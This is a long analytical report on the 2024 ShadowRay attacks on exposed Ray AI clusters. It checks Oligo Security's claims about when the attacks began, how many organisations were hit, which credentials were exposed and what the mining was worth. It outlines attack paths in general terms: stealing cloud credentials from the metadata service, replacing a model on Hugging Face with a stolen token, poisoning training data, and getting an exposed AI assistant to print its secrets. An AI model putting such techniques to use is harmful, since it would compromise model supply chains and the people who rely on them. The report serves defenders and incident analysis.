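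The scale of the campaign is weak evidence that the attackers were experienced. One person with a script can send the same job to thousands of addresses, and Protect AI had already released a Metasploit module that submitted jobs to Ray. The account's high ranking on the mining pool suggests that its owner controlled a lot of computing power, but someone new to crime could have acquired that quickly from clusters that required no password.

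## When did the attacks begin, and how long did intrusions last?

Attackers may have broken into at least one Ray cluster by 5 September 2023, but Oligo Security published no evidence that they controlled any single machine for seven months. Its report contains two findings dated 5 September 2023 and one dated 21 February 2024, and none covers a single machine from break-in to discovery.

### What "at least 7 months" refers to

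Oligo Security wrote that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for the last seven months, that some machines had stayed compromised for at least that long, and that attackers had had at least seven months to use the hardware. A campaign can last seven months even if each intrusion lasts a day, because attackers keep finding new clusters. The claim about individual machines is harder to support because it requires a dated break-in on a particular machine and some sign that the intruder still had access months later.

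Oligo's figure of "at least seven months" is also rounded up. Its report came out on 26 March 2024, 203 days after 5 September 2023 and ten days short of seven months. "About seven months" would have been fair, but unless Oligo had earlier evidence that it did not publish, "at least" was not justified.

The first miner Oligo noticed was installed on 21 February 2024, 34 days before the report, which gives a much shorter period. Oligo did not say whether the miner was still running when the report came out, so the miner may not have run for all 34 days. Oligo also did not make clear whether "first" means the earliest miner or just the first one it found, in which case other miners may have been running for longer.

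Oligo's researchers described the campaign as recently discovered and based their estimate of the hardware's value on clusters they had seen in "the last few weeks alone". They must have reconstructed any earlier activity in the seven-month period from records.

### An open port and a reverse shell

Oligo linked the miner to September through internet-scan data, which showed that an IP address had been accepting connections on "the target port" since 5 September. Oligo took this as a sign that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public. The report does not make clear whose address this was. It could have belonged to the machine the attackers were mining on or to a server the miner connected to.

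Neither reading establishes a break-in. If the address was the victim's, the data show roughly when outsiders could first reach a program on the machine. The owner may have opened the port to let a colleague submit jobs, and an attacker could have found it that day or five months later. The miner arrived 169 days after the port opened, and the scan data do not show what happened in between. If the address was the attackers', the data show that their server was running, but they may have been using it against other software. Cloud providers also reassign addresses, so someone else may have held this one in September.

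Oligo's better evidence appears only in an image caption, which dates the "oldest record of reverse shell we observed on a Ray cluster" to 5 September 2023. If the date is right, somebody was already running commands on that cluster by then. This record may be why Oligo elsewhere dates the "first evidence of an attack" to 5 September.

Oligo does not explain why the port and the shell have the same date. They may belong to one attack. If the scanned address was the server that received the shell, it could be expected to start accepting connections on the day a cluster first connected to it, and the two records would support each other. Or someone at Oligo may have attached the scan date to the image by mistake. Oligo's cautious wording is slight evidence of a mistake, because a dated reverse shell would have shown that attackers were using the flaw before it was public. But the caution was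 about the breach involving the miner, and the shell may have been on a different cluster.

Even a genuine shell from September would not show that an intrusion lasted seven months, because Oligo found some reverse shells active when it looked but did not say that this was one of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that one shell in the 2025 campaign had been open for 22 hours.

The September record suggests that the cluster had been running for a long time, because Ray normally loses its job history when a cluster shuts down. If the Jobs API stayed open throughout, the attacker could have returned at any point, though they may not have done so. Oligo may have meant this continued access when it wrote that machines had been compromised for months.

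### Was the flaw a zero-day?

The September date falls between the private reports of the flaw and its public disclosure.

| Date | Event | Days before Oligo's report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2023 | Bishop Fox finds the missing authentication | 217 |
| 28 August 2023 | Bishop Fox reports it privately to Anyscale | 211 |
| 5 September 2023 | The port in the scan data starts accepting connections; Oligo's oldest reverse shell has the same date | 203 |
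| 16 November 2023 | Protect AI publishes its findings on Ray and an exploit module | 131 |
| 27 November 2023 | Bishop Fox publishes its advisory | 120 |
| 21 February 2024 | Someone installs the first miner Oligo noticed | 34 |
| 26 March 2024 | Oligo publishes its report | 0 |

The date of Protect AI's publication comes from Bishop Fox. Rapid7's *Ray Agent Job RCE*, a catalogue entry for a Ray exploit module, lists the disclosure date as 15 November.

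The reverse shell is dated only eight days after Bishop Fox wrote to Anyscale, but this does not mean that anyone leaked the report, because the flaw was easy to find. According to Protect AI, Sierra Haex and Dan McInerney found several serious flaws in Ray in less than an hour. Haex's main finding was that Ray ran commands without authentication, which an attacker could also have noticed by reading Ray's instructions for submitting jobs.

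Whether this makes the flaw a zero-day depends on the definition. The term usually means a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. The September evidence does not show that, because Anyscale had acknowledged Bishop Fox's report on 29 August, a week before the reverse shell, and had left out authentication on purpose. Some people also use the term for a flaw exploited before it is public. A shell on 5 September would meet that definition, since Bishop Fox's advisory came 83 days later. A third definition, a flaw with no patch, is less useful here. Anyscale never issued a patch, so the flaw would still have counted as a zero-day in March 2024, four months after the public warning.

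Oligo's researchers told TechTarget, for its article *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, that they had evidence of attackers exploiting CVE-2023-48022, but that ShadowRay was not considered a zero-day at that point. This fits the flaw's status in March 2024, when it was already public, but does not settle whether attackers had used it before November 2023.

One entry in Oligo's list of the attackers' addresses helps date the activity, though Oligo's report does not mention this. The entry is an Interactsh subdomain, presumably the one in the test job. Interactsh's standard software begins each subdomain with an identifier that encodes its creation time, and this one decodes to 6 December 2023. If the attacker's clock was right, the job that used the subdomain ran at least nine days after Bishop Fox's advisory. At least some of the activity Oligo found therefore probably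 came after the disclosure, and the people behind it could have learned of the flaw from the published warnings.

### How "might have started" became "since September 2023"

Later accounts were less cautious than Oligo about when the attacks began. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* reported that criminals had been exploiting the flaw since at least September 2023, "two months before the issue was publicly disclosed", though the gap was closer to three months. The article also quoted Oligo's sentence about the open port, including the words "might have started". It did not mention the reverse shell, which would have supported its claim better.

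Other summaries gave the date without the caveat. SoS-VO's *Hackers Exploit Ray Framework Flaw to Breach Servers, Hijack Resources*, a digest of a news report, reported Oligo's claim that attacks had been under way since at least 5 September. Wiz's vulnerability database describes the flaw as "actively exploited since September 2023". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, repeated the claim that some devices had been compromised for at least seven months.

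MITRE ATT&CK lists the campaign as first seen in September 2023 and last seen in March 2024, citing Oligo for both dates. March is when Oligo published its findings, so "last seen" does not mean that the attacks stopped then. MITRE ATLAS dates the incident to 5 September 2023 and marks the date as accurate to the day. That is too precise for a campaign against many clusters, because 5 September is only the date of the earliest evidence Oligo reported.

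The account changed further as other organisations repeated it. Colter and colleagues, writing for MITRE in September 2024, said that unknown attackers had used the vulnerability "over the span of 7 months". The security company CrowdStrike, a partner in the same project, wrote that attackers had exploited a "previously unknown vulnerability" and mined cryptocurrency "undetected for seven months". Anyscale knew about the flaw before the earliest dated attack, and the flaw was public for the last 120 of the 203 days. Oligo also did not establish that every owner had missed the mining. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) dated the theft of more than $1 billion worth of data to September 2023. Oligo's figure of almost a billion dollars was for machines and computing power, not stolen data.

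These repetitions add no independent evidence, and some of the references are circular. In 2025, for example, Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that Oligo had "observed" exploitation of the flaw in late 2023 and cited MITRE's ATT&CK entry, which relies on Oligo's 2024 report.

Accounts of when the later campaign began also differ in certainty. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that it "could have been active since September 2024", while SecurityWeek reported that, according to Oligo, it "has been active" since then.

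Attacks may have begun by September 2023, as the later accounts say. MITRE's "first seen" date is reasonable if Oligo dated the reverse shell correctly, but it relies on one record that outsiders cannot check. The claim that individual machines stayed compromised for seven months has even less support.

### What would settle the duration for one victim?

To measure how long an intrusion lasted, a cluster's owner would need to date the first unauthorised command, find signs of later activity and establish when the attacker lost access. Ray's job history could show when the first command ran, but only if the history is complete.

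Cloud bills last longer and would show whether the cluster started renting extra machines. They are less useful if the company was already paying for its GPUs around the clock, because a miner on those machines would add little or nothing to the bill. Records of processor use would reveal more, if the owner collected them independently of Ray. In the 2025 campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a cluster where Ray's dashboard showed GPU use at 0% while a miner was using the GPUs.

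Network records are probably the best evidence. They can show which outside addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Oligo published the addresses of several reverse-shell servers and mining pools, so an owner with saved records could search for the earliest and latest connections to them. Daily connections to the same mining account from September to March would indicate one long intrusion, while a single connection in September followed by a miner in February could mean two short ones, perhaps by different people. However, many owners may not have kept such records for seven months, or collected them at all.

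A mining pool has to track what it owes each account, so its payment history could help date the campaign by showing when the attackers' account began earning. It would not show how long any particular victim was affected. Oligo published the account's rank on one pool but not its payment history.

No victim is known to have published any of these records, and Oligo did not name the organisations it had contacted. An Anyscale spokesperson told TechTarget that, to the company's knowledge, no customers had reported malicious activity possibly related to the flaw. This is little evidence about organisations that ran the free version of Ray themselves, since they had no particular reason to report a break-in to Anyscale. Oligo could answer part of the question without naming anyone by publishing the full job record for the September reverse shell and whatever it later found on the same cluster.

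## How many organisations were hit, and in which sectors?

Attackers probably broke into a few hundred Ray clusters, but nobody has published a reliable count of the organisations that owned them. All the 2024 figures for break-ins come from Oligo Security, which put some in its report and gave others to journalists. One of its researchers, Avi Lumelsky, gave Help Net Security further details for *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024). The only independent figure comes from Censys, which scans the internet for machines and programs that outsiders can reach. Its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gives a count of exposed dashboards.

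| Source | Date in 2024 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security | 26 March | "Thousands" | Compromised servers |
| Oligo Security | 26 March | "Hundreds" | Compromised clusters |
| Oligo Security | 26 March | "Hundreds" | Companies whose Ray systems had been exposed |
| Lumelsky, to Help Net Security | 27 March | "Hundreds" | Clusters Oligo had seen compromised in the past three weeks |
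| Oligo, to TechTarget | 27 March | Around 500 | Exposed IP addresses, possibly belonging to hundreds of organisations |
| Censys | 28 March | 315 | Hosts with an exposed dashboard |

### One address, many machines

The figures look contradictory partly because they are in different units. A scanner counts hosts, which are machines at IP addresses that respond to it. A Ray cluster may have only one such address but many nodes, each a separate server. An organisation may own several clusters.

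In an invented example, a weather-forecasting company rents 40 machines and joins them into a Ray cluster. Only the head node has a public address, so a scanner finds one host. If an attacker submits a job through that address, the job can reach every node, so a researcher could report either one compromised cluster or 40 compromised servers. If the company also runs a second exposed cluster of ten machines, the scanner finds two hosts and 50 servers are at risk, but they all belong to one organisation.

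Real clusters seem to have followed this pattern. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that each cluster used a public IP address and that most contained "hundreds to thousands of servers".

Counting organisations is even harder. Oligo told TechTarget that one cluster's address could represent anything from one user to millions, presumably because a company may use the cluster to run a service for its own customers. The exposed addresses were also spread across several cloud providers, and public records for such addresses usually list the provider, not the customer renting the machine.

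### Which figures can be true together?

Most of Oligo's round numbers are compatible with one another. For example, if attackers had broken into 300 of the 500 exposed clusters, and those clusters averaged ten nodes each, they would have compromised 3,000 servers. If each cluster had one owner, those servers would have belonged to at most 300 organisations.

The "hundreds" of compromised clusters numbered at most about 500, if the 500 addresses cover everything Oligo found and each cluster had one address. Oligo also wrote that most of the clusters it had "identified and reported" were already hacked. If those were the same 500 clusters, more than 250 had been compromised, but Oligo does not say whether they were the same.

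Lumelsky's description of cluster sizes is harder to reconcile with a total in the "thousands". Even if Oligo had found only 200 compromised clusters, and just over half of them had 200 servers each, the total would exceed 20,000, which "thousands" would understate. Perhaps most clusters were smaller than Lumelsky suggested, or Oligo counted only some of their nodes. Lumelsky also used the word "servers" loosely. In the same statement he said that "hundreds of servers" were still vulnerable and exposed, which makes sense only if he meant clusters or addresses, since a single cluster could contain that many servers.

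Oligo's 2025 account, in which Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 exposed servers, does not settle the matter. It describes the "thousands" of servers from 2024 as compromised in one passage and as exposed in two others. Both descriptions could be correct if attackers had compromised most of the exposed servers. But one of those passages refers to a "few thousand" exposed servers in 2024, while an image caption describes a tenfold increase to more than 200,000, which implies about 20,000 in 2024.

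The gap between Oligo's 500 addresses and Censys's 315 hosts is less of a problem. Censys counted hosts on a single date, two days after Oligo's report, and some owners had closed their ports by then. Oligo told Help Net Security that it had helped multiple companies whose clusters were no longer exposed. Scanning services also differ in how they recognise a program, so they rarely find exactly the same machines.

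### Exposed or compromised?

Censys found exposed Ray dashboards on 315 hosts, which it described as "affected". It could not see which version of Ray they ran, but this matters little because no version at the time checked by default who was submitting a job. A much bigger limitation is that Censys could not see whether anyone had broken into the hosts. For evidence of break-ins, it relied on Oligo's report and press coverage of that report.

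Some of the 315 hosts may have been protected. Censys reported that 77% of them, or about 243, had an exposed login page, although Ray's dashboard did not ask users to log in. Censys did not explain this. Some owners may have put a login page in front of the dashboard, or the page may have belonged to another program on the same host.

Censys also found that the Netherlands had the most hosts, followed by Afghanistan, the United States, China and Belgium. This ranking is a poor guide to where the victims were, because companies can rent machines in other countries and the databases that match IP addresses to countries contain errors. Afghanistan's second place is surprising and may be such an error, though Censys gave no numbers for individual countries.

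Press coverage often failed to distinguish exposure from compromise. VentureBeat wrote that the flaw had let attackers exploit the AI workloads of "thousands of companies". Oligo had written only that thousands of "companies and servers" were exposed, and later in the same report put the number of exposed companies in the hundreds. In an April follow-up, VentureBeat wrote in the headline that "thousands" were still exposed, but the article's only current count was Censys's 315 hosts.

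The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* kept closer to Oligo's wording. Its headline refers to exposed companies and its text to compromised servers, but a hurried reader could easily combine the two into thousands of compromised companies. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, does roughly this when it describes attackers running code "across thousands of companies".

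The same entry lists other headlines from that week. Ars Technica reported thousands of hacked servers, which matches Oligo's claim. The Register wrote of "thousands" of vulnerable firms, which at least describes exposure. Forbes reported that hackers had breached the AI servers of hundreds of companies, but Oligo's report gives "hundreds" only for exposed companies. SecurityWeek's headline referred to hundreds of hacked clusters, which is probably the safest short description of Oligo's findings. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) used the same count in its headline but opened with thousands of servers "under attack".

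Oligo was partly responsible for the confusion. When it addressed "the scale of exploitation" in its statement to TechTarget, it said there were "many vulnerable machines", which doesn't tell us how many were exploited.

### Which sectors?

Oligo named education, cryptocurrency and biopharma as affected sectors. Elsewhere in its report, it listed medical companies, video analytics companies and "elite educational institutions". Both lists end with "more", and neither gives numbers. They probably overlap, since a drug developer could count as both biopharma and medical. "Cryptocurrency" presumably refers to the victims' business, not to the attackers' mining on their machines.

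No known source gives a breakdown of the victims by sector. MITRE's ATT&CK entry only repeats the first of Oligo's lists. The OECD entry gives the industries as "IT infrastructure and hosting" and "digital security", and lists only businesses as affected. These industry labels seem to describe the kind of software involved, because they leave out the universities and medical companies in Oligo's report.

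Oligo did not explain how it identified the clusters' owners. A company's name in a job's command or in a database address would reveal the owner, but a cluster running generic training code on a rented machine might have nothing to identify its owner. The sectors Oligo named may therefore be those whose clusters were easiest to identify.

MITRE describes the campaign as "targeting" the three sectors, which suggests that the attackers chose them, but Oligo's evidence does not support this. In describing what the targeted clusters had in common, Oligo discusses miners and reverse shells, not the owners' line of work. The variety of victims is consistent with attackers taking any open cluster they could find.

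### The three "very well-known" organisations

The most specific public claim about the victims comes from Oligo researchers who spoke to Forbes. *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*, a summary of the Forbes article by the radio company Audacy, reports that the victims included at least three very well-known, large organisations and dozens of smaller ones. The researchers did not identify the three largest, but said that they were household names and might have had "thousands of compromised machines". According to the OECD list, Forbes published its article on 26 March, the same day as Oligo's report.

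The claim therefore adds detail to Oligo's account without independently confirming it, and Oligo's report does not mention the three organisations. If the claim is right, those three could account for most of the "thousands" of compromised servers, and many of the other clusters could have been small. The "dozens" of smaller victims are also fewer than the "hundreds of organizations" Oligo suggested to TechTarget. Oligo may have identified dozens of owners and estimated the larger number from the addresses.

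Slack is not a known victim, but Oligo found Slack tokens on compromised clusters, which put Slack customers at risk. Slack's spokesperson, Dolleen Cross, told Forbes that this was "an unfortunate incident" and expressed sympathy for any affected customers. The hackers got in through Ray, where they could find tokens for Slack and OpenAI, and not "through Slack and OpenAI", as stated in Audacy's headline.

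Oligo's report lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI only as organisations that use Ray, citing Anyscale, and Oligo did not name them as victims. Security Boulevard added Netflix and Cohere as users in its opening sentence, right after stating that thousands of servers were under attack. Techzine went further. It called the affected parties "prominent" and said Oligo had suggested that Amazon, OpenAI, Uber, Spotify, Netflix and LinkedIn might have been affected.

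No published evidence connects any of these famous Ray users to a compromised cluster. Their use of Ray doesn't show that they are among Oligo's three household names, because a company can use Ray widely and keep every cluster on a private network. Oligo wrote that it had notified numerous companies privately, but no organisation is known to have come forward as a victim of the 2024 attacks.

### What Anyscale's customers reported

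Anyscale told TechTarget that it had notified all its customers that the flaw did not affect them, and that it knew of none who had reported related malicious activity. This is compatible with Oligo's findings, because people can run the free version of Ray without being Anyscale customers.

Anyscale's customers were also the users least likely to be hit. The company said in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), published on 27 March, that the clusters it hosts have authentication enabled. It told Help Net Security that its platform checks requests to these clusters and lets customers restrict access to particular IP address ranges. According to Anyscale, Oligo's evidence concerned misconfigured clusters running the open-source version of Ray.

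A day later, Anyscale told Help Net Security more broadly that it had received no reports of malicious activity from "users or customers". That group includes people who ran Ray themselves, but Anyscale would only have heard from those who noticed a break-in and chose to report it. Oligo had already told the company about the attacks, so the lack of user reports shows how little it could learn by waiting for users to contact it.

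Along with its update, Anyscale released a tool that lets owners check whether their Ray ports are open to the internet. Anyscale wrote in a footnote that it might collect the IP addresses and open ports sent to its server, partly to learn how common the misconfiguration still was. This data could provide a second count of exposed clusters, but it would miss those whose owners never ran the tool, including owners who did not know they had a problem.

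## Which credentials and data were exposed, and what is known to have been stolen?

The attackers repeatedly printed the file where Linux stores password hashes, the only credential theft that Oligo Security reported seeing in the clusters' job histories. Oligo also found keys, tokens and database passwords on compromised machines, where an intruder could have read them, but it published no evidence that the attackers had copied or used them.

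### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence of theft is a job history that shows a command and its output. A secret found on a compromised machine is weaker evidence. The intruder could run commands there and so could probably have read the secret, but may have wanted only the machine's computing power. Statements about what an attacker could do with a secret are weaker still, because that depends on whether the secret still worked and what access it gave.

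Oligo put all three kinds of statement in one list, under the claim that a trove of sensitive information "has been leaked". That could mean that attackers took the information or only that they could have. News reports chose the stronger meaning. The Record wrote that the hackers had leaked the trove themselves, and SecurityWeek described the attackers as "stealing" it. In 2025 two of the original researchers, Lumelsky and Elbaz, also went further, writing that the 2024 attackers had used the servers to steal secrets and extract data from live AI work. They added no new evidence for this, though they may know more than they have published.

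The table separates what Oligo observed from what Oligo did not show. GCP and Azure are Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, Lambda Labs rents out GPU machines, and Stripe processes online payments.

| Credential or data | What it opens | What Oligo observed | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashes | Accounts on the machine, if the attacker can guess the passwords | Attackers' jobs printed the file several times | Whether anyone recovered a password |
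| Private SSH keys | Other machines that accept the same key | Several keys on compromised machines | Any login to another machine |
| Database passwords | Production databases, in some cases with the power to change them | Passwords within an intruder's reach | Whether anyone copied, changed or encrypted a database |
| Cloud access (AWS, GCP, Azure, Lambda Labs) | Storage, machines and other services, depending on the account's rights | Access from compromised clusters, many of which ran as root | What rights the access carried, and whether attackers used it |
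| Kubernetes access | The system that runs a company's containers, and possibly the secrets stored in it | Access to its control interface | Any change to a container or theft of a stored secret |
| OpenAI tokens | Paid services at the owner's expense | Tokens, which Oligo reported to OpenAI | Any use by the attackers |
| Hugging Face tokens | Private models, and the power to replace models if the token allows writing | Tokens that Oligo said allowed this | Any download or replacement of a model |
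| Stripe tokens | A company's payment account | Tokens for the live payment system | Any fraudulent payment |
| Slack tokens | A company's messages, and the ability to post in some channels | Tokens within an intruder's reach | Whether anyone read or sent messages |
| Models and datasets | A company's research, and the behaviour of its products | Production AI work on compromised machines | Any copying or alteration |

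Oligo did not publish how many clusters held each kind of secret, so it is unclear whether a typical victim exposed one kind or every kind. It also did not say whether it had checked that the tokens worked. It may have identified the live Stripe tokens from their labels alone, because Stripe marks its keys as "live" or "test".

MITRE's ATT&CK entry on the campaign is more restrained than most press coverage. The only credential theft it lists is the reading of password hashes, and it does not list copying data out of a cluster or altering a model. Its description of how the attackers got in does mention exposure of sensitive data.

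### How much were the password hashes worth?

When someone sets a password, Linux runs it through a one-way calculation and stores the result, called a hash. At each login, Linux repeats the calculation on the password entered and compares the results. An attacker who has the hash cannot reverse the calculation, but they can guess passwords on their own computer, run each guess through the same calculation and look for a match. The victim's machine is not involved, so it cannot limit the number of guesses. The attacker may find a common password in seconds but may never find a long random one.

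The hashes may not have been very useful to the attackers. People usually log in to rented cloud machines with SSH keys, and many accounts on them have no password, so the file contains a placeholder instead of a hash. Oligo referred to stolen hashes, so at least some of the files presumably contained them, but it did not report how many accounts they covered or whether the owners had reused those passwords elsewhere.

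Printing the file may also have been a quick way for the attackers to check a job's privileges, since normally only root can read it.

Each time, the output went into the job's log, so the theft exposed the hashes to later intruders too, unless somebody deleted the job.

### Why secrets collect on these machines

A training program may need to fetch a dataset when nobody is there to type a password, so its credentials have to be stored where the program can read them. An intruder who can run programs on the same machine can often read them too.

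Developers often store credentials in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and passes on to the programs it starts. This keeps tokens out of the code, which is good practice if the code is public. However, if a variable was set when Ray started, a stranger's job will normally inherit it, and a short command will print it in the log. An intruder with root access can also inspect the variables of other running programs. The environment variables in Oligo's screenshots included secrets for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and databases.

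Configuration files can contain secrets or their locations. On a typical Ray cluster in Amazon's cloud, Bishop Fox researchers used the log-reading flaw, CVE-2023-6021, to read a set-up file in the home directory of Ray's user account. The file gave the location of the private SSH key that Ray used to log in to the cluster's other nodes. The researchers read the key the same way and used it to log in.

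The set-up file also shows that this cluster ran Ray inside a container. The key gave access to an account on the host machine whose group could run commands as root. An intruder with limited rights in the container could therefore have taken control of the host. Upgrading to Ray 2.8.1 would not have protected the key from a submitted job that ran under the same user account.

Oligo also warned that a single SSH key could open many machines. Companies often create machines from one template, and any key the template accepts will open every machine made from it. An intruder could use such a key to reach more processors, or to get back in after the owner had closed the Ray dashboard.

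If a researcher types a database password as part of a command, the machine may save the whole line in its command history. Oligo found command histories on many of the compromised machines and warned that they could reveal production secrets and what the machine was for. TechTarget attributed this warning to Flores Garcia of Bishop Fox, but it closely follows a sentence in Oligo's report. Ray's job list can expose secrets in the same way because it shows the command that started each job.

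Other AI software gathers secrets in the same way. In a January 2026 test included in MITRE ATLAS, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed control pages for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw. On various installations, its configuration file held unencrypted credentials for Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. When O'Reilly had the assistant print its environment variables, the output included secrets for other services.

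### How a machine's cloud credentials work

Some secrets are issued on request instead of being stored on the machine. On Amazon's cloud, an owner can give a machine a role, a set of permissions that any program on the machine can use. The program requests temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that outsiders cannot contact directly. Ray needs such a role because its autoscaler starts and stops other machines.

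Bishop Fox obtained these credentials in a laboratory test in November 2023. Ray's dashboard could fetch logs from a given web address, but it required no login and did not check whether the address led to a log. When the researchers gave it the address of the metadata service, it returned the credentials.

The credentials were valid for about six and a half hours. The researchers loaded them into Amazon's command-line tool and confirmed that Amazon accepted them. By default, Ray's nodes had full rights over virtual machines and storage. With those rights, an intruder could generally read or delete files elsewhere in the same cloud account, including files unrelated to Ray.

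Bishop Fox then used the credentials to take over another virtual machine. The researchers changed its start-up instructions so that it would connect to them whenever it started. When they switched it on, they got a command line with root access. The machine did not have to be running Ray or be open to the internet, because the researchers changed it through Amazon's management interface.

The test relied on CVE-2023-48023, which is a separate flaw from the open Jobs API and was fixed by Anyscale in Ray 2.8.1. The credentials could still be within reach after the fix, because a job runs on the machine and can contact the metadata service unless the owner has restricted access to it. Bishop Fox noted that an attacker could try this by submitting jobs.

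This experiment used a test installation, so it is not evidence of what the ShadowRay attackers did. Oligo listed access to four cloud providers among its findings, but the only detail it gave was that many clusters ran as root. Root gives control of one machine, while a cloud role gives rights over an account, and a cluster can have either without the other.

Later accounts claimed more than Oligo had. VentureBeat wrote that the cloud access could leak customer databases and source code, which is possible if the access rights were broad enough. MITRE ATLAS wrote that the researchers had observed "cloud environment keys" and Kubernetes secrets. Oligo had written only that the clusters had access to the cloud environment, and that access to Kubernetes would let attackers steal its secrets.

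### What an intruder could do with a Hugging Face token

Suppose a hospital software company trains a model that sorts X-ray images and keeps it on Hugging Face. Its Ray cluster has a token with write access so each training run can upload an improved version. An intruder submits a job that prints the environment variables, then copies the token from the log.

The intruder no longer needs the cluster. From another computer, they use the token to download the model, change it and upload it under the same name. Hugging Face accepts the upload because the token belongs to the company. The next time a hospital's server fetches the latest version, it receives the altered model. A read-only token would let the intruder copy private models but not replace them.

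An altered model might give wrong answers or run code when someone loads it. Security researchers had demonstrated both by August 2023. MITRE ATLAS describes how researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face. It also describes a test in which a researcher known as threlfall_hax created fake company accounts on the site. Employees thought the accounts were official, joined them and uploaded private models, which gave the researcher full control over the files. The researcher hid a remote-control program inside a model and uploaded it again, and the model still worked normally.

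The company in the example would have some ways to catch the change. Hugging Face keeps a history of uploads, and a customer can load a fixed version of a model instead of the latest one. But somebody has to check the history, and an upload made with the company's own token looks much like an ordinary one.

Oligo wrote that attackers could use the tokens it found to add models and overwrite existing ones, which could spread an attack to other machines. It documented no case of this happening.

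### Did the attackers tamper with AI models?

Ars Technica reported that the attacks had led to tampering with AI models. Tampering would be much more serious than an exposed token, because a tampered model could harm people who don't use Ray.

Oligo's report does not support Ars Technica's claim that AI models were altered. In the closest passage, Oligo wrote that production AI work was compromised, meaning that an attacker "could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy". Oligo added that an attacker could also steal models or infect them during training. VentureBeat also described these as possibilities. Ars Technica may have read "compromised" as "altered".

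It may also have had information from the researchers that never reached the report, as some other journalists did. But Oligo would have had good reason to publish any finding of an altered model, because its report presented ShadowRay as the first known campaign against AI work in progress. The 2025 retelling by Lumelsky and Elbaz mentions no altered models either, though it describes the earlier thefts in stronger terms than the original report.

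The MITRE ATLAS entry on ShadowRay is classed as a real incident and lists a compromise of the victims' model supply among the techniques used, which could lead a hurried reader to think the compromise was confirmed. The description says only that Hugging Face tokens "could allow" an attacker to replace models. The entry also lists the collection of models and data as a technique, again with the word "could". It does say that the researchers had observed production work running on the clusters.

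The attackers apparently wanted to make money, which also makes tampering less likely. Miners earn money until the owner notices them, and a damaged model might prompt an investigation. An attacker who wanted to harm a particular company would have different priorities, but Oligo found no sign that these attackers chose their victims for that reason.

None of this proves that every model on the compromised clusters was sound. Tampering can be hard to detect, especially if the attacker changes the training data rather than the finished model. In a separate study summarised by MITRE ATLAS, researchers found that poisoning as little as 0.01% of training data collected from the web could be enough to affect a model. An owner could detect changes to a model file by comparing it with a trusted earlier copy. A model trained during the intrusion has no such copy, so the owner would have to check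 its training data and code, or retrain it.

### Did anyone use the exposed secrets?

Oligo reported every OpenAI token it found to OpenAI through its bug bounty programme, which let the company cancel the tokens and look for unusual use. Oligo did not say what OpenAI did with the reports, or whether anyone had already run up charges on the accounts.

Oligo described no similar reports to Hugging Face, Stripe or Slack. But it notified many affected companies and offered help, so some owners may have replaced those tokens themselves.

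The job histories are not enough to establish whether the attackers took other secrets, because they do not normally record what someone typed into a reverse shell. Copying a token takes seconds, so it would be surprising if nobody had done it. But a criminal who used a script only to install miners on hundreds of clusters may never have looked at what else was there.

The evidence of theft is firmer for the later campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that attackers in 2025 searched for AWS credentials and stole credentials for MySQL, a widely used database program, from the environment variables of Ray jobs and from configuration files. The stolen credentials gave full control of a database used by a live product. These thefts show that intruders on Ray clusters sometimes want more than computing power, but they don't establish what happened in 2024, because the attackers were different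 people.

Even in that report, Lumelsky and Elbaz distinguished the credentials attackers had taken from the material they could have taken. One server was connected to shared storage with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The researchers described the archive as exposed but did not report that anyone had downloaded it.

### Why removing the miner is not enough

An administrator may discover an intrusion because a miner has slowed the cluster. Removing the miner restores the cluster's normal speed, but if the intruder has already copied an OpenAI token, OpenAI will normally accept it until it expires or somebody revokes it.

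The owner therefore has to replace every secret the intruder could have accessed, even without evidence of theft. They should close the open port first, because otherwise the intruder can return and read the replacements.

The way to replace a stolen credential depends on its type. A company can cancel a token on the website of the service that issued it. For an SSH key, the owner has to remove the matching public key from every machine that accepts it and from the template used to create new machines, or new machines will accept the stolen key. Temporary credentials from a cloud role expire within hours, but an intruder who can still run jobs can request new ones.

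An intruder may also have used a secret to create another way in. The altered start-up instructions in Bishop Fox's test would have opened a new connection each time the machine started, even after the original credentials had expired. In the 2025 campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz found that attackers had added their own SSH key to the keys a machine accepted for root access. Replacing only the company's keys would not have removed the attackers' key.

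Replacing the exposed secrets does not recover data that an intruder has already copied. To find out whether any data was copied, the owner needs records from the services those secrets give access to, such as database logins, storage downloads and charges on the OpenAI account. The job history and environment variables help show which services to check, so the owner should save them before shutting the cluster down.

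## How much computing power was taken, and what was it worth?

The attackers used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency, but nobody has published how many machines they used, for how long, or how much they earned. Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It did not show its calculation, and the only price it cited was for one of the most expensive machines on Amazon's cloud.

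### How mining turns processor time into money

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose users share a public record of transactions. In many cryptocurrencies, computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to that record. As Fortune explains, they do this by guessing a number, and the winner receives new coins, which can be sold.

To check a guess, a miner combines it with the batch of transactions and runs the result through a hash function, a one-way calculation. In the usual test, described in Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), the output must begin with a required number of zeros. The output is in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1, so each extra zero doubles the average number of guesses needed. Twenty zeros take about a million guesses and thirty take about a billion. There is no shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its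 processors can make per second.

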